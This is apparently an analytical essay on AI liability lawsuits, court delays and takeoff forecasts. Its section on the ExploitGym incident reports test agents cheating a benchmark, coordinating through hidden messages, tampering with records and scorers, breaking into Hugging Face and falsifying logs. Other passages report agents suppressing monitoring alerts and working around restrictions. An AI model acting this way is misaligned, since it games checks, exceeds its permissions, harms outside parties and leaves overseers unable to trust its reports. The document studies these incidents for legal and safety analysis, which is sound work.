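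Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. OpenAI denied liability and argued that he had misused the product. By October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and governments had started to bring their own.

| Case | Filed | Main claims | Status |
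|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Product liability, negligence | Parties agreed to settle, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Product liability, negligence | OpenAI denied liability, November 2025 |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 2026 | Dangerous product, deception about its safety | Pending |
| British Columbia v. OpenAI | September 2026 | Failure to report a school shooter's activity | Pending |
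| Eight states v. OpenAI (separate suits) | 14 October 2026 | Breach of state consumer-protection laws | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Pending |

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. In earlier chatbot lawsuits, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and Utah sued Snap, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. Florida wants civil penalties and limits on collecting children's data. It also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*. The state's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation in April into whether ChatGPT advised a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University, according to the radio station 97.9 The Vibe.

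The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and misled the public about the risks. In its petition, Iowa also accuses the company of failing to warn or restrict users, especially minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). A state that sues for deception generally doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a family's case.

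British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting. If the claim succeeds, developers might have to monitor their users more closely, but the ruling would not directly require them to monitor their own AI agents.

Two of these efforts do bear on loss of control. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the eight states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* explains that a private plaintiff in Hawaii has asked a court to make OpenAI restore a promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research.

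The demand about self-improving models is remarkable in a consumer protection case. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would need something close to a licence for its most important research, although no legislature had created one. The judge would also have to decide what counts as showing that a model is aligned, which researchers can't agree on. A court seems much more likely to order better warnings and parental controls, because those address the deception the states allege.

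### The break-in at Hugging Face

The court case that has come closest to loss of control concerns a test. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can break into software. Each agent had to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

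METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and the agents that received them started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages in a shared system for installing software, where others could find them. Over the next few days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

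Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they tried to replace the targets, alter their own records and learn how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, grew out of these efforts and involved about 700 agents. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the proofs the agents already had would have passed.

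Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Neither aim involves seizing power, but the agents cooperated on a large scale, and many went along with the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. In about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated, an agent had also made it look as if it had run a different command. All the examples of this that METR saw were small, but a court that relied on such records would need to know which ones to trust.

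METR's investigation has limits as evidence. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They saw more than a thousand full records, but there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope, which left out some related incidents, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR states that it disclosed in the report any removals that were important to its conclusions.

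This was not loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, but for several days it didn't know it needed to. The agents' runs ended on OpenAI's own computers, and METR does not describe any copies that survived elsewhere.

### The states' response

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August, thirteen days after the announcement (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its documents and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed it could run them safely.

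That last request has a drawback. Developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and a company that stopped them might unknowingly release a model that is good at hacking. Better isolation would prevent the same accident and still give developers that information. The letter allowed for this, because OpenAI could resume testing once it had shown that it had the agents under control, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough.

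Ignoring the letter would have been risky even though it was not a court order, because a judge could punish OpenAI for destroying relevant documents if the states later sued. Alabama announced its own investigation later in August. California had also opened one, and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office.

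California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without enough monitoring. It says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also alleges that other OpenAI agents attacked databases, public websites and foreign government systems holding health information, and that some gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

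These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer most of them in court. Some rest on its own admissions. The state writes that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). California is using "loss of control" more loosely than most people who worry about takeoff, since it could include an agent that escapes a test and is back under control the same day.

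The state makes two legal claims in its 31-page complaint. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, by deceiving the public when it promised strict control and constant oversight. The second is public nuisance, a tort that covers conduct endangering or seriously interfering with a whole community, such as a factory poisoning a town's air. A court can order whoever causes a public nuisance to end it.

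Public nuisance law partly solves the problem of internal deployment, because California can ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests models it has never sold, without finding an injured plaintiff. But the state still had to learn about the danger, and it might not have if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion. California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents.

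The public nuisance claim could fail, because courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond traditional cases such as pollution. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. A California appeals court took a broader view in 2017, when it upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint. OpenAI's position on control looks weaker than Johnson & Johnson's, because OpenAI's agents were running on its own computers when they attacked.

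Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the conduct it is suing over. The state's lawyers also bring takeoff into the case. They quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and they mention the company's efforts to have AI models build the next generation of models. A judge in San Francisco may therefore have to consider how much weight to give a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

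Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. His first point is not much of a legal defence, because a defendant can't excuse its conduct by showing that others do the same. It is a stronger point about policy, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to test their agents as before, at least until someone sued them too.

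### How common these incidents are

Other developers have had similar accidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal.

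Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a small Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, but the incident still took up police time. The police objected more to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip than to the tip itself.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Together with OpenAI's 80 or more, these incidents are good evidence that agents often exceed their limits, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. The Hugging Face attack may be one incident on OpenAI's list even though 700 agents took part. Another company could count each agent separately, or fail to notice most of them. A developer that runs a million tests will also have more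 accidents than an equally careful one that runs a thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to come first and to make organisations cautious. At OpenAI, small failures did come first. The attorneys general cite news reports that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions, and that earlier tests had found cases where monitoring was disconnected. These failures had caused OpenAI no losses, and no court had penalised it for them. If those reports and California's allegations are right, OpenAI had several warnings and still went ahead with a test it wasn't ready for.

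### Whether lawsuits changed what companies do

Lawsuits seem to have changed how companies treat young users. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the steps the company had taken since, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A year after Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause.

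The clearest example is Meta's August 2026 settlement, which ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement bound only Meta, but the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A company that has to bear the cost of a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to bear it too, and this may be one way for a single lawsuit to influence an industry.

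There is no comparable example for loss of control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had been fighting the Raines' lawsuit for more than ten months, and Florida had accused it only five weeks earlier of ignoring safety warnings. Neither case led OpenAI to monitor its test agents well enough. The cases may have been unlikely to do so, because parental controls and secure testing environments are different pieces of engineering, probably built by different people.

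The two kinds of harm may still have related causes. The eight states allege that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be agreeable because that keeps people talking, and the agents in July were trying to satisfy a scorer. In both cases, a system may have learned to do well on a measure instead of doing what its users or developers wanted. A lawsuit that made OpenAI fix that general problem could reduce both dangers, but one that made it add break reminders for teenagers would do nothing about the agents.

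Companies seem to have made their changes mostly in response to the agent incidents themselves. METR's researchers first went to OpenAI on 29 July, five days before the 15 states wrote. Pusateri also dates the company's new safeguards to the break-in. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after reviewing its own incidents.

One possible exception is OpenAI's announcement, on the day California sued, that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Four such agreements can hardly have been written that day, so the lawsuit itself didn't produce them. The investigation that led to the lawsuit might have, because OpenAI had known about the investigation for months.

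Changes caused by lawsuits are hard to identify if, as people who put liability first expect, companies respond before anyone sues. A company that improved its safeguards in July because its lawyers foresaw a case in November would look the same as one that improved them because the accident had frightened its engineers. OpenAI had another reason to listen to its lawyers. In June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and companies that do so must tell investors about important legal proceedings. The legal newsletter *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* argues that this duty covers the state investigations, and that a court order restricting the product would be a greater risk to the company.

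The lawsuits may also discourage companies from disclosing problems. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Ramakrishnan warned that liability would punish this kind of openness. METR had a similar worry, and admits that a fear of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. California in effect argues that OpenAI disclosed too little, but the state would have had less to quote if the company had published nothing.

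### Whether these incidents are the near misses that liability needs

The Hugging Face attack has much of what Weil and Hanson look for in a near miss. The victim survived, the courts are open, and OpenAI could pay a very large judgment, since investors valued it at $852 billion when Florida sued. Given how often such incidents occur, Hanson's expectation that partial failures will be far more common than disasters appears to be right for today's agents.

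It is less clear what the incidents imply about more capable agents. Yudkowsky would say that these agents got caught because they were too weak to avoid it. Their failure shows that today's training can produce systems that cooperate against their developer's wishes, but not whether a stronger system would fail as visibly. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones to learn what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. A jury would need the same information to estimate how close the company had come to something worse.

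The existing cases don't require an estimate of how likely the agents were to cause a catastrophe, even to set the penalty. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California can collect up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000, about half the value of the computing credits METR used to investigate one of them. If it instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled, the maximum could be far larger.

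Hugging Face could bring its own claim for damages, though the usual limits on purely financial losses and on punitive damages would apply.

Hanson's formula would give only a rough figure for what OpenAI owes. Two of his eight conditions clearly hold, because OpenAI's software acted as an agent and could do a wide range of tasks. A court might add negligent monitoring, deception through the altered records, and theft, since the agents used stolen credentials. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were improving themselves or that their values had changed greatly. If, as before, M is $1 million and F is 3, and Hugging Face lost $1 million, OpenAI would owe $18 million if the court found that only the two clear conditions contributed to the harm, and $486 million if all five did.

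## How long cases take and how fast AI could advance

California took about four months to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. That is quick for a government, but a complaint only starts a case. Whether a ruling arrives in time depends on how long courts take, which court statistics measure well, and how long a takeoff lasts, which can so far only be forecast.

### How long a lawsuit takes

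In American federal courts, the median civil case that reached trial in the year to June 2026 took 33.7 months to get there, up from 28.3 months in 2021, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. About a quarter of the civil cases still open in June 2026 were more than three years old.

Harrow's wait would depend heavily on where it sued. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which covers the whole country despite its title, puts the median wait at 18.8 months in Eastern Virginia, 29.9 in Northern California, 53.5 in Southern Ohio and 73.3 in Eastern California. The same federal rules of procedure apply in all four districts, so a case doesn't have to take six years. Part of the difference is workload, since Eastern California had about 1,700 pending cases per judgeship and Eastern Virginia had 471.

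Very few civil cases reach trial. Of the 355,243 that ended in the year to September 2025, only 1,462, or 0.4 percent, ended during or after a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. Half of the civil cases that ended in the year to June 2026 took less than seven months. Many were simple disputes, but Harrow could still get its $4 million within a year if Northgate settled.

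Cases over large disasters take much longer. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that several years or even decades can pass between a tort claim and a final judgment. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay fishermen and other residents $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed repeatedly, and in June 2008, more than 19 years after the spill, the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million, roughly equal to the compensatory damages.

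Other parts of the legal system moved faster. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased in double hulls for tankers, within 17 months of the spill. Exxon settled the federal and state governments' main claims for about $900 million in 1991. The punitive award took 19 years, and Weil's near-miss scheme depends on punitive awards. A company that owes $2 billion for a catastrophe that never happened would have strong reason to appeal as often as Exxon did.

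### What delay does to the outcome

An industry can grow a great deal while a lawsuit is pending. The *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still far from a decision in May 2026. Wilf-Townsend recounts that in the first months of 2026 the case file grew from entry 1,082, a request for records of what Microsoft's Copilot had produced, to entry 1,266, a letter about questioning an expert witness. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

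Because of this growth, Wilf-Townsend expects judges to hesitate before ruling against the developers. He calculates that the AI investments Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 would together equal the world's 25th largest national economy, between Sweden and Argentina. A judge could write a respectable opinion either way on whether training on copyrighted text is legal, so the size of the industry could decide the outcome.

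*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors, fits his account. By May 2026, it had produced the only copyright ruling to cost an AI company a large sum, leading to a $1.5 billion settlement. But Judge William Alsup ruled against Anthropic only over pirated copies of books and didn't find that training itself broke the law, so Anthropic could pay and keep building models in the same way.

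The case also shows that courts can be fast. The authors sued in August 2024, and Anthropic agreed to settle in September 2025, about a year later. Copyright litigation therefore includes both a very slow case and one that took about as long as a fast takeoff.

Delay favours whichever side can live with the present situation, and that isn't always the AI company. Wilf-Townsend points out that a hospital unsure who will pay when an AI system makes a mistake may not use one until the rules are clear. Anthropic might have been stuck with the Defense Department's supply-chain label for years if it hadn't won an early injunction.

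In a dispute about dangerous research, that would usually be the developer. Harrow's claim for $4 million doesn't threaten the AI industry, so a judge could rule for Harrow as easily in 2030 as in 2027. But some of the eight states' lawsuits demand limits on self-improving models, and by the time a court reached that demand, investors might have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on such models. Delay therefore makes it hardest to grant the orders that would do most to prevent a loss of control.

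### Forecasts of a fast takeoff

Courts would have time to settle the law before a takeoff that starts late, and to correct mistakes during one that lasts a long time.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones with no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both forecasts came true, the two milestones would be less than a year apart.

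They used several methods, which gave different dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match the latest evidence, has a median of February 2027. Most of these methods assume that the same recent burst of progress will continue, so they would all be wrong if it ended. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It accepts that its modelling may contain errors, but doubts that any would change the main conclusions.

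In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

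The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an earlier milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, he was the group's most bullish member and gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Estimates of a takeoff's length are scarcer. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the same takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. In a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, which the November update cites, superintelligence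 arrives in about a year if improvements to AI software alone are enough to keep progress accelerating.

In 2025, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated that once AI could do all AI research, there was about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research similarly compresses many years of progress into months.

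Opinion outside the group varies widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. In 2018, Christiano argued that a slow takeoff was more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics.

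### Whether progress is already speeding up

In November OpenAI published a measurement of how well 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 predicted unseen text from the company's own code. It tested each model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The score, called loss or log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

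That doesn't mean AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more useful. Most of the improvement came from the second stage of training, which doesn't affect pretraining loss, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A measure that missed so much progress before 2026 could easily exaggerate it now. OpenAI also used a small sample of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a quirk of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this and takes the data as further evidence of acceleration.

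On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was simply catching up. gw points out that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. The steep fall could then come from applying two years of human ideas with a lot of spare computing power. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

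Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note from 5 December. Two broader indices of AI capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text. A model might therefore get much better at predicting single words without improving as much on long problems.

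A similar dispute concerns Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on this index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. If each company got a single boost from the same technique, Anthropic's later boost is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this reading some support. It found acceleration on three of four measures, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best.

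There is strong evidence that AI has been improving faster, but much weaker evidence that each improvement will make the next one come sooner, which a takeoff of about a year depends on. If two companies each adopted a powerful technique, progress would speed up, but it could then continue at the new pace for years without speeding up further. Seeing whether the pace keeps rising in 2027 would help settle the question, but by then it would be late to start a lawsuit.

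### What could slow a takeoff

Experiments could hold research back even if AI did everything else much faster. Suppose experiments that AI can't speed up take 30 percent of a research project's time, and AI makes the other 70 percent ten times as fast. The project then takes 37 percent as long, so research moves about 2.7 times as fast. If the other work became instantaneous, research would still be only 3.3 times as fast, and ten years of progress would take three years, which is barely enough time to bring one federal case to trial. These numbers are invented, and AI might also find ways to learn more from each experiment.

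Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that they also expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay a takeoff, leaving aside any help from AI. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, would give courts more time to deal with harms to customers, but it would help less with a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Developers could also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company commit not to train models below a certain loss until it has reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. A company could stay within the limit while making its models more capable through the second stage of training.

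### Rounds of correction

A simple ratio shows how these timescales fit together. If a takeoff lasts T years and one legal cycle lasts C years, the number of rounds in which courts can correct a mistake is:

N = T / C

A cycle here runs from the complaint to an appeal ruling that other companies can learn from. At the federal median, the trial would start after nearly three years, and the verdict and appeal might add another year or so, for a cycle of about four years. The table is only illustrative. Besides the four-year cycle, it includes a one-year cycle, about as long as *Bartz* took to settle, and a 19-year cycle like the one after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

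| Length of one legal cycle | Ten-year takeoff | 18-month takeoff | One-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 rounds | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 19 years | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If a case takes four years, courts could get a rule wrong early in a ten-year takeoff, see the consequences and correct it. A one-year takeoff would end three years before they decided their first case.

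The ratio is too pessimistic in some ways. Courts can hear hundreds of cases at once, and a case that began before the takeoff could end in the middle of it. Some useful rulings also come early. Seven months after Megan Garcia filed her lawsuit, the judge decided that a chatbot app could count as a product, although the ruling didn't bind other courts. Hearing more cases at once wouldn't help, though, when one court needs another's answer first, as when trial judges need an appeal ruling that hasn't been made yet.

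In another way, the ratio is too optimistic, because it measures only calendar time, not how much AI changes in the meantime. If Northgate releases a new model every six months, a four-year case ends with a ruling about a model eight generations old. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the median wait for a federal trial would cover about five and a half years of progress at the old rate. After that long, a ruling that a company had to keep its agents away from the internet might still be useful, but a ruling that a particular safety test had been adequate probably wouldn't be.

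The start date of the takeoff matters too. A federal case filed in December 2026 that goes to trial would typically get there in the autumn of 2029. Even in the slower version of the *AI 2027* scenario, the takeoff ends before then, in mid-2029. If superintelligence is 15 years away, there is time for several rounds of cases before the takeoff begins, however short the takeoff is. Shorter cases would also help, whether through stricter deadlines or courts' own use of AI.

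### Deterrence before a verdict

Supporters of liability can accept all this, because they expect companies to respond before any verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that slow litigation can strengthen the incentive to respond, because companies fear years of legal fees, document requests and bad publicity.

Delay alone takes away surprisingly little of the threat. Suppose Northgate expects to owe $100 million in four years and could earn 10 percent a year on its money until then. The judgment is equivalent to a bill today of:

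$100 million / 1.1⁴ ≈ $68 million

That is still a good reason to spend $20 million on better monitoring. But suppose its managers see only a 25 percent chance that a court will be able to make them pay in four years, because by then their AI may have transformed the economy or put them beyond anyone's reach. The threat is then worth about $17 million, less than the monitoring would cost, so doubt about the courts' power weakens the deterrent far more than the four-year wait does.

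A company has the most reason to expect liability when the law is already clear. Northgate's employees know without a new precedent that carelessly destroying someone's refrigeration can lead to damages. They are much less sure whether a court would apply strict liability, or award punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Company lawyers can't tell managers to expect a rule that no court or legislature has adopted. To expect liability, Northgate must also think that victims would find out what happened, which is less likely when the accident stays inside the company.

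The copyright cases show that an uncertain legal threat can be a weak deterrent. Wilf-Townsend cites a count of 105 copyright lawsuits filed against AI companies by May 2026, yet he saw no obvious sign that developers had stopped training on copyrighted material. They may have expected to win, or decided that falling behind would be worse than losing in court. The hospitals he describes face similar uncertainty and may respond by avoiding AI altogether, since they lose little by waiting to buy a new tool. A developer that waits may fall behind its competitors. Unclear law may therefore deter cautious users more than the companies building the most capable systems.

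The threat of legal action is weakest for developers who are sure that superintelligence is a year away, but few managers can be that sure. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved by more than a year during 2026. If a developer bets on a fast takeoff and is wrong, it will still exist when its case comes to trial.

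## Which legal powers can act within days

A court or an official can stop an AI company long before any trial. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked a government order against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. These powers are fast because whoever uses them has to prove less first, which also makes mistakes and abuse more likely.

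| Power | Who can use it | What they must show | Speed in a recent case | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | A judge, if someone with a right to sue asks | The plaintiff will probably win and can't wait for a trial | 17 days | Yes, if the plaintiff knows about them |
| Supply-chain designation | The defense secretary | A significant risk to the department's systems | 3 days | No, it only limits what the department and its contractors use |
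| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department | A risk of foreign military use, with no proof to a court first | Hours | Partly, through a company's foreign staff |
| Data-protection order | A European privacy regulator | A likely breach of privacy law | 2 days | Yes, if training uses personal data |

### Preliminary injunctions

Anthropic's contracts barred the Defense Department from using the company's model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a later court opinion, recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180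 days.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin held a 90-minute hearing on 24 March and granted a preliminary injunction two days later, according to BingX's *US judge issues preliminary injunction pausing Pentagon's Anthropic ban on Claude*. The legal publisher Chambers reports that she found Anthropic would probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favoured granting one. Anthropic had argued that business partners were already rethinking their contracts, Axios reported in *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). Lin delayed the order by seven days to let the government appeal, according to DW, so relief was due 24 days after Anthropic sued.

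The judge took until late August to rule that the department had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her quick injunction lifted only part of the penalty, because the department had also designated the company a supply chain risk under a second law. An appeals court in Washington upheld that designation in September by two votes to one, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

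An injunction against an AI developer would be harder to get. Suppose Harrow asks a judge to stop Northgate from using its agent for internal research. In Winter v. NRDC (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Northgate would reply that it has fixed the flaw. Federal rules also require a private plaintiff to put up money to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges can set a low amount, but pausing a model that earns billions could cost Northgate far more than Harrow is worth.

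A judge can forbid training or internal use as easily as a sale, so an injunction can cover unreleased models if someone with the right to sue learns of them.

### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

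At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Partial access returned on 26 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

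Under export law, the Commerce Department can send a single company a private letter that immediately requires it to get a licence, without consulting the public. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had previously used these "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In Anthropic's case, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the company's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* that he also threatened criminal charges.

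The Commerce Department didn't need agreement from anyone outside it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve such letters (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had assessed the risk itself.

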